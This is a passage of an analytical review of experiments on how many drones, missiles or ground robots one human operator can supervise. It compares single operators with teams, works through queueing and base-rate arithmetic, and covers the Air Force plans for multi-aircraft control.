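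The displays were also old. Porat and colleagues remark that the starting problem may now seem archaic, and few operators today would check a drone against a sheet of paper. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested a modern system with six professional pilots from Wing, a drone delivery company. The pilots watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather while simulated drones made deliveries by themselves. One 60-minute session had about 27 to 31 drones in the air on average, and the other had about 76, with a peak of 96. The researchers estimated workload mainly from body sensors and found that it did not differ significantly between the sessions and generally stayed in the normal range. A standard workload model had predicted overload in both sessions, even though the researchers had adjusted it so that each added drone counted for less than the one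 before.

Adams and colleagues write that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance. That is too strong for a test of six people, all of whom had the larger fleet in their second session, when practice could have hidden some of the extra load. A few pilots were also slow to notice a bad-weather report and had not paused deliveries when the researchers questioned them some minutes later. But the experiment suggests that 15 was a limit of those displays and drones rather than of human attention, because an operator has no reason to watch for faults that the software handles without help.

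Results are less encouraging when each drone needs some management. In *FleetScape* (2026), pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 inspection drones on a mixed-reality map table while dealing with disruptions to satellite navigation. Output per drone fell slightly between 5 and 10 drones and more between 10 and 15, while the pilots' workload ratings rose. Total output could still have grown, because 15 drones produce more than 10 unless output per drone falls by a third or more.

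### Controlling two drones, then three

In the second study, ten men controlled the drones' routes and cameras. Seven had operated military drones and three had operated other military camera systems, and they averaged 5.6 years of experience.

The first task was to follow a moving vehicle through a simulated city, with five to nine similar vehicles around it and buildings that sometimes hid it. Each man did six scenarios of three or four minutes with one drone and the same six with two. With two drones, the operator controlled one camera at a time, and the other drone positioned itself accordingly.

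The operators had a camera locked on the target 31 percent of the time with one drone and 42 percent with two, a statistically significant gain. Without being told to, many of them set one camera to a wide view and used the other to follow the target close up. The second drone gave these operators another view of the same vehicle, while in the Illinois experiment, where it made pilots worse at searching, it added a second route and a second set of targets.

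If each drone had the target locked 31 percent of the time, independently of the other, at least one of them would have it locked 52 percent of the time. The operators reached 42 percent. Part of the shortfall arises because two drones flying together often lose the target behind the same building, but some of it may come from the difficulty of working two cameras.

In the second task, the operator used three drones. Two guarded a building with several entrances while the third scanned a shoreline, and when a suspicious vehicle left the building, the operator had to track it. Each scenario lasted four minutes and contained eight events, never two at once. Only three of the ten men completed the scenarios with some success, and the other seven gave up before the end.

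This result is hard to reconcile with the study's headline claim that one operator can control up to three drones, because most experienced operators could not do so on these tasks. The figure of three comes from the third study, in which single operators had extra tools and an easier mission.

### Why fifteen and three do not conflict

The software compared every reading with its normal range, so the operators watching for faults had work to do only when an icon changed. Their workload depended mostly on the number of faults, and an extra drone with no fault added little more than another icon.

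With cameras, no icon or other signal on the screen showed when a suspect vehicle drove out of the building, so the operator had to keep watching every picture, even when nothing was happening. Each added drone took up some of the operator's attention for the whole mission. The operator also had to decide which vehicle mattered and steer the camera to keep it in view.

The two numbers cannot be added together either. The men who supervised 15 drones did not operate cameras, so their result does not mean that someone controlling three drones could also watch another dozen for faults.

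### One operator against a team

The third study gave a lone operator and a team the same job. They had to watch a building, report every vehicle that entered or left, and track any that matched a suspicious description. Six men took part in the comparison with two drones and eight in the comparison with three.

Some of the single operators had tools that the teams did not. They could draw a path for the camera to follow, list points for it to revisit, tie one drone to the other, or steer a drone by moving its camera.

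| Measure | Two drones: two operators | Two drones: one operator | Two drones: one operator with tools | Three drones: three operators | Three drones: one operator with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departing vehicles missed | 2% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Arriving vehicles missed | 3% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Suspect vehicles missed | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Same vehicle reported more than once | 15% | 5% | 5% | 25% | 8% |
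| Time for the mission to stabilize (minutes) | 10 | 6 | 2 | 13 | 3.5 |

With two drones, the second operator was almost no help. Pairs missed about as many vehicles as one person did, took longer to settle into the mission, and reported the same vehicle twice far more often. They described the work as calm to the point of boredom, while single operators found it challenging but not too hard. Single operators did not miss fewer vehicles with the tools, but their settling time fell from six minutes to two. Some of that drop may be due to practice, because the tools came in a second phase.

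With three drones, the team performed significantly better, even without the tools. If 100 vehicles leave the building, the three-person team misses one and the single operator misses three. Whether that difference justifies paying two more operators depends on how important the vehicles are. The team also reported far more vehicles twice, so a traffic count based on its reports would be too high unless someone removed the duplicates.

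The researchers tested five other men with four drones, but found the results too muddled to analyze. Single operators felt lost in front of four pictures, and some ignored at least one of them. The four-person team talked constantly and still filed many duplicate reports.

Porat and colleagues take this as evidence that one operator cannot control more than three drones. However, single operators with the tools missed no more vehicles with three drones than with two. They took longer to settle in and reported more vehicles twice, but these losses were modest, and the researchers have no usable scores for four drones. It is also unclear why operators could manage three drones here when seven of ten men in the second study could not. The tools may be the reason, but the mission was also simpler, since all the drones were watching one building and there was no shoreline to scan. Nobody controlled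 three drones without the tools, so the simpler mission is just as good an explanation.

There were also few teams, since eight men can form only two separate teams of three, and five men only one team of four. The significant result for three drones is probably based on counting each reported vehicle as a separate observation, so it is stronger evidence about these teams than about teams in general.

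### Driving and watching ground vehicles

The fourth study used unmanned ground vehicles that patrolled a border fence at 7 kilometers an hour. Ground vehicles are harder to automate than aircraft, because a positioning error of a meter or two, harmless in the air, can put a vehicle in a ditch. In the starting arrangement, one person drove and another watched a second camera for hazards on the fence. Six experienced soldiers from an engineering unit worked this way, and three others tried the alternatives. Each trial lasted about an hour and included a total of 100 obstacles, fence hazards and vehicle faults.

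| Measure | Driver and observer, one vehicle | One person doing both, one vehicle | One observer, five vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify an obstacle (seconds) | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Obstacles missed | 3% | 6% | 4% |
| Time to identify a fence hazard (seconds) | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Fence hazards missed | 2% | 5% | 3% |

One person who both drove and watched took nine seconds to identify a fence hazard, during which the vehicle travels about 17 meters. An observer with a driver beside them took three seconds, during which it travels 6 meters. All the missed obstacles were holes in the ground, which are harder to see than a log, and each could stop the vehicle.

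The same three men did better when they watched five vehicles and drove none. That fits the Air Force finding that people can search several videos at once if searching is all they have to do. Driving needs constant small corrections, and each glance at the fence interrupts those corrections. The two-person crew stopped late for hazards because the observer had to tell the driver about them first.

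The result suggests that several drivers could share one observer to save staff, though the researchers did not test this. Five vehicles, each with its own driver and observer, need ten people. If one observer could watch all five, they would need six. But that observer would have to warn five drivers instead of one, and the delays between two people were already noticeable.

### When one person has the advantage

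Porat and colleagues conclude from these studies that one operator does better than a team when the tasks are similar or the drones watch overlapping areas, because a team has to spend effort on coordination. They conclude that a team does better when the camera pictures are unrelated.

The rule makes sense because a person who sees a van leave one camera's view and appear in another's knows at once that it is the same van, while two people have to talk to find out. But none of the studies varied only the overlap. In the third study, one building was the target throughout. With two drones, the single operator did as well as the team, but with three the team did better. The clearest support comes from the ground vehicles, where splitting two very different jobs between two people helped a lot.

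For everyday operations, the researchers recommend that one operator control two drones, or three when needed, and supervise up to six if the drones cover related areas. Their results support two and three, though three is on the high side. Nobody in the four studies worked with six camera feeds, so six is the researchers' judgment. They also cite a calculation for drones tracking targets in a city, in which the first two drones helped most and any beyond four added almost nothing. If that holds, there is little reason to give one operator more than four.

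A stricter standard would give even lower numbers. In *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, a military study of the ScanEagle surveillance drone, five of six operators strayed into prohibited airspace when they managed more than one drone. Some also overlooked faults while handling other faults. A unit that cannot accept a single airspace violation would limit most of these operators to one drone, even if they found every target. Porat and colleagues did not set such a standard in advance.

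They also recommend building tools for teams. Operators who share drones need to know what their colleagues are doing, or they will report the same event twice. The researchers' most successful tool, Castling Rays, showed each operator which drone had the best view of the target at that moment, so that operators could swap drones sensibly.

### Other experiments with teams

In most experiments elsewhere, a second operator made the work easier but did not double the results. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 48 novices search for explosives with simulated ground robots, alone or in pairs, and compared what they found in the first 20 minutes. People working alone found 5 bombs on average and pairs found about 7. When there were also mines to clear, people working alone found 28 and pairs 30.5. By then the easy mines near the doors were gone, and a second person could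 help little with the rest.

The partners had attention to spare. Each answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone, and felt 27 percent less time pressure. The more one partner took over the mine-clearing, the more mines the pair found, with a correlation of 0.89. That figure exaggerates the benefit of specializing, because Whetten and colleagues measured specialization as the difference between the number of robots each partner ran, which can only be large if one partner runs a lot of robots.

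Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli also found duplicate work in *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots*, in which 24 pairs of volunteers each controlled 24 simulated rescue robots. Half the pairs shared all the robots, and the others split them, 12 to each person. Both groups found about the same number of victims. The pairs who shared reported a lower workload, apparently because the better searcher could take on more, but they also deleted more of their own marks, partly because both partners sometimes marked the same victim.

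Fixed roles avoid much of this. In *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015) tested ten teams of three people with nine vehicles. In some missions each person ran all the vehicles of one type, and in others each had one of every type and could take any job. Teams without fixed roles sent two vehicles to the same place about 17 times per mission, compared with 10 for teams with fixed roles. Teams without fixed roles were also slower overall, but coped better when work arrived in bursts. The statistics for the difference in speed are doubtful, because the paper reports a p-value of 0.01 for a test value of 1.484, but that value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.24.

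The same researchers then gave 24 new teams without fixed roles an aid that shrank and whitened any target a colleague had already claimed. Some missions also had a list of unclaimed targets. With both aids, teams finished each target in 242 seconds instead of 292, sent about 5 chat messages instead of 14, and made fewer duplicate assignments. Their workload fell from 50 to 46. This is the best evidence for the Israeli advice on tools, and it comes from a larger sample than any of the four Israeli studies.

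Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, found a similar benefit with eight pairs in a simulated nuclear plant. One partner flew a drone that could detect radiation, and the other drove a robot with an arm that could shut a valve. Pairs finished in 293 seconds on average when they sat together with one shared display, compared with 385 when each partner saw only their own robot's camera. When they shared the display but sat in different rooms, they took 352 seconds and their workload score was 58, compared with 38 when they sat together.

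The evidence for lending drones on demand is weaker. In *Sharing the Control of Robot Swarms Among Multiple Human Operators*, Miyauchi, Lopes and Groß (2023) let the partners in 26 pairs send each other simulated robots during some missions. The robots traveled less in total and participants liked the option, but it did not reliably raise scores. Those robots steered themselves along a chain to the new operator, who had no camera feed to take over. When a drone changes hands while following a suspect, the new operator has to make sense of its video, and the suspect may be gone by then.

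## Why the reported vehicle limits differ

In experiments so far, the reported limit for one operator ranges from two vehicles to fifteen. Much of that spread comes from differences in the operators' tasks, but some comes from how many vehicles researchers chose to test and what they counted as too many.

| Experiment | Vehicles tested | Limit reported | Who flew and navigated | Target task | Participants | Basis for the limit |
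|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois pilots (2003) | 1, 2 | 2, with reservations | Pilot steered, or software did | Find hidden bunkers and inspect buildings | 36 student pilots | Most tested |
| Ruff's armed drones (2002) | 1, 2, 4 | 4 | Software, with varying operator control | Find and destroy targets | Simulator operators | Most tested |
| Air Force videos, second experiment | 1, 2, 4 | None | Software | Spot parked vehicles with open tailgates | 18 laboratory staff | No standard set |
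| Academy cadets (2004) | 3, 5 | None | Software, with cadets approving new routes | Pick out tanks in still pictures | 24 cadets | No standard set |
| Dunlap's armed drones (2006) | 4, 6, 8 | 4 | Software proposed routes | Approve proposed targets | Simulator operators | Designers' choice |
| MIT armed drones (2005) | 4 | 5 | Software, with operator rerouting | Arm and fire at assigned targets | 12 people, mostly military | Cost model |
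| RESCHU (2009) | 5 | 5 | Software, with operator rerouting | Find a named object with the camera | 74 volunteers | 70 percent ceiling in a simulation |
| Air Force munitions | 4, 8, 16 | None | Software | Classify targets in still pictures | 12 laboratory staff | No drop in targets attacked |
| Tomahawk (2007) | 8, 12, 16 | 12 | Missile | Choose a missile for a known target | 42 Navy personnel | Significant drop at 16 |
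| Israeli camera operators | 1 to 4 | 3 | Software, with operator directing routes and cameras | Follow and report vehicles | 5 to 10 experienced men per study | Confusion with 4 |
| Israeli fault monitors | 5 to 20 | 15 | Software | None | 5 experienced men | Operators felt they were losing control at 17 |

### Limits that depend on the range tested

An experiment cannot report a limit higher than the largest number of vehicles it tested, unless researchers extrapolate with a model, as the MIT team did to get from four armed drones to five. The Illinois researchers stopped at two drones and Ruff's team at four, so those figures show only that operators managed that many to some standard. The Tomahawk experiment started at eight missiles, twice Ruff's maximum. Only the Tomahawk and Israeli limits clearly come from adding vehicles until operators had trouble.

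Researchers presumably choose how many vehicles to test according to how many they expect operators to manage, and they expect more when the vehicles do more for themselves. This can make automation look more helpful than it is. Suppose operators could manage six drones with either of two control stations. A team that expects little from the first station tests two and four drones and reports a limit of four. A team that expects more from the second station tests four, six and eight and reports a limit of six. A reader comparing the reports would conclude that the second station lets operators manage two more drones, although the stations are equally good.

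Reviews can report different limits from the same experiment. Cummings and Guerlain found that performance dropped with 16 missiles, so *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, the 2007 review by Cummings and colleagues, gives the limit as 12. But Chen and colleagues, reviewing the same experiment for the US Army in 2010, wrote that 16 missiles were the limit before performance declined. A planner using the Army review would assign each operator a third more missiles than one using the 2007 review. Chen and colleagues also gave 17 aircraft as the number that air traffic controllers could handle well, although Cummings and Guerlain had cited 17 as the number at which controllers did worse.

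Training also differed widely. The Illinois pilots practiced for 10 to 12 minutes and the operators of the MIT armed drones for at least 90 minutes, while the Israeli operators had years of experience. But experience does not explain the order of the limits, since the experienced Israelis struggled with four cameras while laboratory staff in Ohio sent 16 munitions to their targets. Differences between the tasks seem to have mattered much more than differences between the people.

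### The 2007 review and its levels of automation

In their 2007 review, Cummings and colleagues tried to explain the spread in reported limits by how much of the work the software did. They listed nine cases, with the largest number of vehicles an operator had "effectively controlled" in each. The numbers ranged from one drone, for an Illinois pilot steering by hand, to 12 Tomahawk missiles, and included 11 aircraft from an air traffic control study.

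The reviewers graded the automation of three control loops in each entry: flight, navigation, and mission management. They condensed the usual ten-level scale to six. Flight got the highest grade in every entry, so it explains none of the differences in the limits. For the drone and missile entries, the limits rose fairly consistently with the automation of navigation. They were one and two where the operator navigated by hand, two to five where software helped but the operator still had some input, and eight and twelve where software did all the navigating.

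The limits track the level of automation in mission management much less closely. Four entries are graded as management by consent alone, and their limits are 2, 4, 4 and 12. The reviewers suggested that limits rise from four or five vehicles to eight or more when software acts by exception, or with more freedom, in either navigation or mission management. But Ruff's drones sometimes navigated by exception, and their limit is listed as four because nobody tested more.

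The grades are uncertain. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* acknowledges that the reviewers assigned them afterwards, by interpretation, to studies designed to answer other questions. For the MIT armed drones, the review grades the automation as ranging from offering a short list of options to management by consent. Chen and colleagues matched the four versions of that software to steps 1, 2, 4 and 6 of the ten-step scale, which run from fully manual to management by exception. The two reviews therefore disagree about both ends of the range, even though Cummings worked on the experiment.

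The Tomahawk grade is also doubtful. The review classes the choice of missile as management by consent, but the software only listed the available missiles and did not propose one for approval. That fits the second or third step of the scale better. With that grade, the operators with the highest limit would have had less help deciding than those with four drones, which reverses the trend in the review.

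The studies also applied different standards, because most relied on the judgment of expert observers. The reviewers considered such judgments valid for describing one experiment, but not for comparing different kinds of mission or predicting the limit in a new one.

Cummings and colleagues wrote that the actual number of vehicles one operator can manage would depend on reliability, communications, the mission, its complexity and tempo, and the operator's training. They did not claim to have found a maximum for each level of automation. They also warned that all the drone studies used identical vehicles and that real operators work as part of a team.

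The review's explanation for the highest limits is more useful than its grades. Missiles and munitions fly fast and do not come back, so there is little time or fuel for the operator to do more than give them a goal. Each one therefore creates little work. If that is why operators can manage so many, planners should consider how much work the vehicles create before considering how many there are.

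### Counting events instead of drones

Suppose each drone sends an image every 120 seconds, and the operator takes 15 seconds to check it. Each drone then takes up 15 ÷ 120, or 12.5 percent, of the operator's time. Five drones keep the operator busy 62.5 percent of the time and six would take 75 percent, so a 70 percent ceiling allows five. If a better display halves the checking time to 7.5 seconds, each drone takes 6.25 percent, and the same ceiling allows eleven. In general,

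number of drones = 0.70 × time between images ÷ checking time

rounded down. Doubling the time between images has the same effect as halving the checking time. Neither change requires a better operator, yet either would more than double the reported limit.

The number of drones can therefore be a poor measure of the operator's workload. Twelve drones that each send an image every five minutes keep this operator 60 percent busy, while three drones that each send one every 50 seconds keep the operator 90 percent busy.

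Differences this large occur in real experiments. In Hart's four-hour mission, four vehicles took less than 2 percent of the operator's time. Lim's volunteers had six drones and 170 decisions to make in about ten minutes. Each drone needed a decision roughly every 21 seconds, and the volunteers may have been busy about 90 percent of the time. They had only two more vehicles than Hart's operator, but the work may have taken nearly 50 times as large a share of their time.

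The MIT experiment with armed drones is a more direct test because every operator had four drones in both sessions, and only the number of changes to the plan differed (7 or 13). Cummings and Mitchell found that drones waited significantly longer in the session with 13 changes, both in the queue and because the operator had not noticed a problem (p = 0.001 for each). The time operators needed to work on a problem did not change significantly. The experiment had only 12 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but extra drones cannot explain the longer waits. Because of those waits, Cummings and Mitchell were cautious about applying their numbers elsewhere.

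The same arithmetic helps explain why limits are low when operators have to identify targets. If nine images in ten still take 15 seconds, but the tenth shows something suspicious and takes two minutes to examine, the average rises to 25.5 seconds. Each drone then takes up 21 percent of the operator's time, and the ceiling allows only three drones. A search area full of vehicles that resemble the target would lower the limit further, even if the number of targets stayed the same.

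Switching between drones also adds time. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which switching tasks slowed operators' responses by several seconds. If the operator in the example needs five seconds to recall what a drone was doing before checking its image, each check takes 20 seconds and the limit falls from five drones to four. Cummings and Mitchell suspected that this reorientation was part of the waiting they measured, but they could not tell from mouse clicks when an operator had finished reorienting.

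This calculation works only when drones send separate images or alerts. It would suit the Israeli fault monitors, but it would leave out most of the work of the camera operators, who had to keep watching every picture.

### How long an image waits

Utilization shows whether the operator has enough time in total, but not how long each image waits. To find that out, researchers use queueing models, as Schmidt did for air traffic controllers in 1978. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes the approach as following tasks through a system, which lets designers track the operator's workload and the progress of the work.

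In the simplest such model, the average wait before the operator starts on an image is

average wait = utilization × checking time ÷ (1 − utilization)

If each check takes 15 seconds, the average wait is 35 seconds at 70 percent utilization and 135 seconds at 90 percent. The table applies the formula to drones that each send an image every 120 seconds on average, and its last column comes from the same model.

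| Drones | Utilization | Average wait (seconds) | Images that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37.5% | 9 | 3% |
| 4 | 50% | 15 | 7% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 25 | 14% |
| 6 | 75% | 45 | 28% |
| 7 | 87.5% | 105 | 53% |
| 8 | 100% | Grows without end | Nearly all, eventually |

The wait grows faster with each added drone, with no sudden jump at 70 percent utilization. Going from 60 to 70 percent adds 12.5 seconds to the average wait, going from 70 to 80 adds 25, and going from 80 to 90 adds 75. The delays measured in RESCHU also grew gradually.

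For the same operator, drones and task, the limit depends on how much delay the mission can tolerate. If the operator must start on at least 90 percent of images within a minute, the limit in the table is four drones. If the average wait must stay under a minute, it is six. The 70 percent ceiling gives five.

Checking time also affects how long drones wait, even at the same utilization. At 70 percent utilization, images wait an average of 17.5 seconds if the operator takes 7.5 seconds to check each one, and twice as long if each check takes 15 seconds. Equally busy operators can therefore leave their drones waiting for very different times, which is another reason one ceiling does not suit every task.

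The formula rests on strong assumptions:

- Images arrive at random, independently of one another, and at a steady average rate.
- Checking times vary widely, with many short checks and a few long ones (an exponential distribution).
- One operator checks one image at a time, in order of arrival, and works at the same speed whether the queue is long or short.
- The operator notices every image at once, never takes a break, and has no other duties.
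- Images never expire, and drones keep sending them while others wait.

If every check took exactly 15 seconds, the average waits would be half as long. They would also be shorter if each drone stopped and sent nothing more until it got an answer, as some search drones do, but those drones would lose search time. If images expired, the queue would be shorter, but the operator would miss targets instead of identifying them late.

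The timing of arrivals can matter as much as their average rate. Suppose five drones each send an image every 120 seconds, and the operator spends 15 seconds on each image. If the drones take turns, an image arrives every 24 seconds and none has to wait. If all five send at once, the images wait 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 seconds, an average of 30. The operator is busy 62.5 percent of the time either way. Software that staggers the drones' arrivals could therefore shorten waits without reducing the operator's work, if the mission lets the drones arrive at different times.

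The assumption that the operator notices every image is probably the least realistic for drones that need help without sending an alert. In the MIT experiment, unnoticed problems caused far more waiting than queues did. A pure queueing model leaves out unnoticed problems, so its predictions are too optimistic when operators have to find problems themselves.

### Refueling three, five or seven drones

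Two newer experiments left out target identification, which makes it easier to see how extra vehicles affect an operator. In *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload* (Boehm, Matzke and colleagues, 2021), 46 people had to keep a fleet of three, five or seven simulated drones from running out of fuel. The unlabelled drones moved around the screen in straight lines. Participants held the mouse over a drone to see its fuel level and clicked to refuel it.

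Each drone burned 5 percent of a full tank per second, and participants could refuel it only below 25 percent. This left them five seconds to refuel it before it crashed, without an alarm. Refueling added between 50 and 100 percent of a tank, so each drone needed attention again after roughly 15 seconds. By that estimate, three drones together needed a refueling every 5 seconds, and seven needed one about every 2 seconds. Three of these drones produced as many events as 24 of the drones in the example above, though each event took much less time.

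To measure spare attention, the researchers taped a small motor to each participant's shoulder. It vibrated every three to five seconds, and participants pressed a foot pedal when they felt it. They knew the drones took priority, so a late or missed response suggests they had little attention to spare. Participants responded more slowly and missed more vibrations with each increase, from three drones to five and from five to seven.

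The experiment gives no single limit because the best number of drones depends on the measure. Boehm and colleagues report that performance on the refueling task fell sharply with each increase in the number of drones, but average scores rose because people had more chances to earn points. A successful refueling earned 2,000 points, and a crash lost 1,000. Seven drones would be the best choice for maximizing the score, but three would be better if operators needed to have attention left for an emergency.

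Practice helped, but it improved the measure of spare attention only slightly. On the second day, participants responded to the vibration 5.4 percent faster with three drones and 3.7 percent faster with five or seven. Scores improved most and crashes fell most with seven drones. A study that tests people on their first day may underestimate how many drones they can manage, particularly at the top of the range.

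Boehm and colleagues also tried to predict each response to the vibration from events in the previous few seconds, and tested the predictions on people whose data they had not used to build them. Knowing that a participant had just refueled or lost a drone helped little. Predictions were much better with measures of how well the participant was keeping track, such as the number of premature refueling attempts in the last three seconds and how low the whole fleet's fuel was. Spare attention thus changed from moment to moment while the number of drones stayed the same.

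This supports looking at the timing of the work as well as the size of the fleet, though the best predictions still depended on fleet size. Extra drones also brought more refuelings and more positions to remember, so the experiment cannot show whether seven drones would have been just as hard to manage at the event rate used with three.

### Watching swarms that grow and shrink

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, kept the number of events constant while the number of drones changed. The 34 participants, recruited online, watched seven-second clips of flocks of 4 to 24 drones flying across a map. The drones came in four colors. One drone vanished between two and four seconds into each clip, and afterwards the participant named its color and rated the workload from 1 to 7.

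In the first study, 16 people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by two or not at all from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people saw swarms of 8 to 24, with changes of up to 16. Hunt and colleagues compared each clip that followed a change in swarm size with clips that showed the same number of drones but followed no change.

Small changes in the number of drones made little difference to accuracy. With changes of eight or more, participants were less accurate after an increase than when they had already been watching that many drones, and more accurate after a decrease. They rated their workload the same as or lower than usual for that number of drones after a small increase, and the same or higher after a small decrease, as if some of the earlier strain had remained. These differences in ratings faded when the changes were large, which the researchers attribute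 to a kind of mental reset.

The evidence is modest. In the first study, each change appeared four times per person, giving 64 answers per change, so a measured accuracy of 50 percent would be uncertain by about six percentage points either way. The study could easily have missed a small effect on accuracy. The paper reports no significance tests, and a participant who guessed would be right a quarter of the time. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could detect most vanished drones, and that real operators would spend more of their time giving drones tasks and dealing with new problems.

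Still, neither the number of drones nor the number of events easily explains the ratings, because two clips could match on both and feel different. In the simple queue, earlier events matter only through the images still waiting, and here there were none. Hunt and colleagues also write that a universal figure is impractical because the number of robots a person can supervise varies with the task, the controls and the behavior of the swarm.

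The order in which researchers test fleet sizes may therefore affect the limits they report. The Israeli researchers raised the number of drones gradually from 10 to 20 and based the limit largely on when the men felt they were losing control. If small increases make a given number feel easier, the men might have reported trouble with fewer than 17 drones had they started with a large fleet. An operator who takes over a colleague's drones mid-shift has to manage the added drones all at once.

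## How far the results transfer to real operations

A limit measured in a laboratory will apply to real operations only if the real job produces similar events at a similar rate and the operators are similar. Most of the experiments meet neither condition. They left out a few things that would probably help a real operator and more that would make the job harder. There is little evidence from real control rooms, and most of it concerns flying or monitoring drones rather than identifying targets.

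### What the laboratories left out

| Missing from most experiments | What real work adds | The measured limit is probably |
|---|---|---|
| Professional operators | People chosen for the job | Too low |
| Long training | Months of practice on the same displays | Too low |
| Full shifts | Hours of fatigue and boredom | Too high |
| Lost links | Drones that drop out of contact, sometimes several at once | Too high |
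| Deception | Decoys and other attempts to fool the operator | Too high |
| Other duties | Radio calls, messages and briefings | Too high |
| Legal and moral stakes | Slower and more careful decisions | Too high, though operators may make fewer errors |

ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a report by several universities for the US Federal Aviation Administration, has the broadest survey of the participants. Its literature review covered about 100 papers from 2010 to 2020. Of these, 76 reported experiments or usability tests with people, mostly in simulators, and four reported field studies or demonstrations. None of the field studies involved missions like those planned for real use. Participants were often students. Only two papers mentioned any participant experience with unmanned vehicles, and even military participants usually had no piloting experience.

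*Participant Characteristics in Human-in-the-Loop Studies with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles including Aircraft* (Bass, Amey and colleagues, 2022) reviews which human characteristics such experiments consider, from working memory to resilience under stress. They wrote that it remains unclear what characteristics a supervisor of several vehicles should have. Without knowing this, an employer can't easily choose people who would outperform the laboratory participants.

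Recruitment has not become much more realistic since. For their 2026 experiment on swarms of changing size, Hunt and colleagues recruited members of the public online. Participants watched a five-minute video and did a short practice round, in which three correct answers out of seven were enough to continue.

Professionals would probably do better than student volunteers, but the difference may be smaller than expected. Most of the experienced Israeli operators gave up on a demanding task with three drones. ASSURE also found that people who often played video games generally performed better and kept better track of the situation. If students play more than the people employers hire, the laboratory limit could be too high for an ordinary workforce. But gamers also tended to trust automation too much. In one experiment that ASSURE reviewed, gamers primed to trust the software less did 10 percent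 better than gamers primed to trust it more.

Session length matters because attention declines over time. In two-hour experiments described in the review, surveillance performance fell as the session went on, especially when the task was harder and the automation less reliable. In one condition, performance held steady for about 45 minutes before it fell. It recovered near the end, perhaps because participants knew they would soon be finished. A ten-minute mission is too short to show this decline, and an operator six hours into a shift doesn't have the prospect of finishing soon to help them recover.

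Lost links add work that most simulators leave out. ASSURE lists questions that regulators still have to settle, such as whether a drone that loses contact should carry on, return to the last place where the link worked, or rely on another drone to relay its signal. The operator's workload depends on the answers. Jamming or a hill can also cut off several drones together, and they may then reconnect together. If five drones reconnect at once and the operator needs 40 seconds to review each, the last one waits 2 minutes and 40 seconds for its review to start. A model that assumes the drones' requests are independent would predict much shorter waits.

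Decoys can use up an operator's time even if the operator correctly rejects every one. Suppose an operator checks 100 ordinary vehicles an hour, at 15 seconds each. That takes 25 minutes, or 42 percent of the hour. Ten inflatable tanks that each take two minutes to rule out add 20 minutes, which raises utilization to 75 percent. The Illinois researchers camouflaged their bunkers, but camouflage only makes targets harder to find, whereas decoys also add objects to investigate.

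Of the things these experiments leave out, the stakes are the hardest to measure. Lim's volunteers took about three seconds to decide whether to fire on a target in a photograph. A real operator would also have to consider who is standing nearby, whether the rules of engagement allow the attack, and who else must approve it. At one minute per decision, the volunteers' 170 decisions would have taken nearly three hours instead of about nine minutes. Knowing that a mistake could kill someone might make an operator more accurate than a volunteer playing for points, but the decisions would still take longer.

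The choice of measures also limits how useful the results are to a regulator. ASSURE found that only five of the evaluations it reviewed measured safety, for example by counting collisions, lost aircraft or entries into forbidden airspace. Researchers relied heavily on participants' ratings of their own workload. A limit on the number of drones based on those ratings gives little indication of how often an operator flying that many would lose one.

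### When targets are rare

Researchers need enough targets to calculate a hit rate, so they usually plant far more than an operator would meet on patrol. In the second Air Force video experiment, 10 of the 250 vehicles along each route were targets, or 4 percent. On a real road, the figure might be one in a thousand. A smaller share of the operator's reports would then be correct, even if the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

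Take an operator who reports 95 percent of the targets and 1 percent of everything else, and let the cameras pass over 100,000 objects:

| | 4 percent are targets | 0.1 percent are targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 4,000 | 100 |
| Other objects | 96,000 | 99,900 |
| Targets correctly reported | 3,800 | 95 |
| False alarms | 960 | 999 |
| Share of reports that are right | 80% | 9% |

In general,

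share of reports that are right = (hit rate × prevalence) ÷ [(hit rate × prevalence) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))]

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the objects are harmless in both cases. Correct reports fall from 3,800 to 95, so false alarms far outnumber them. For 80 percent of reports to be correct at the lower prevalence, the operator could make only about 24 false alarms among 99,900 harmless objects, or roughly one in 4,200 instead of one in 100.

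Someone has to check the operator's reports because some are false. If a colleague needs five minutes to check each report, the unit spends about 6 minutes per real target at 4 percent prevalence and nearly an hour at 0.1 percent. An experiment that measures only the first operator's workload would miss this time. The unit may have moved work to the colleague without saving any staff.

People also change how they search when targets are rare. In a simplified simulation of baggage screening (Wolfe and colleagues, *Nature*, 2005), participants missed about 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one and about 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. People tend to be more reluctant to report anything when targets are rare, so false alarms probably fall too. Experiments with plentiful targets therefore probably overestimate the hit rate on a quiet patrol and may somewhat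 overestimate the false-alarm rate.

### One pilot for several Predators

The US Air Force had strong reasons to test these limits in real operations. According to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, a Pentagon roadmap called for research into the conditions in which one pilot could control several aircraft. In May 2009, General Norton Schwartz, then the Air Force chief of staff, told a Washington think tank that having one crew at one ground station fly each Predator was "a very Neanderthal way of operating" (Michael Hoffman, *Air Force Times*, 2009).

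The Air Force published its long-range drone plan the same year. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* lists multi-aircraft control among the capabilities expected to transform drone operations, and Schwartz said the program should move toward it. Deptula presented a staffing plan with up to four aircraft per pilot, but it counted only pilots, so it did not depend on one person searching four camera feeds.

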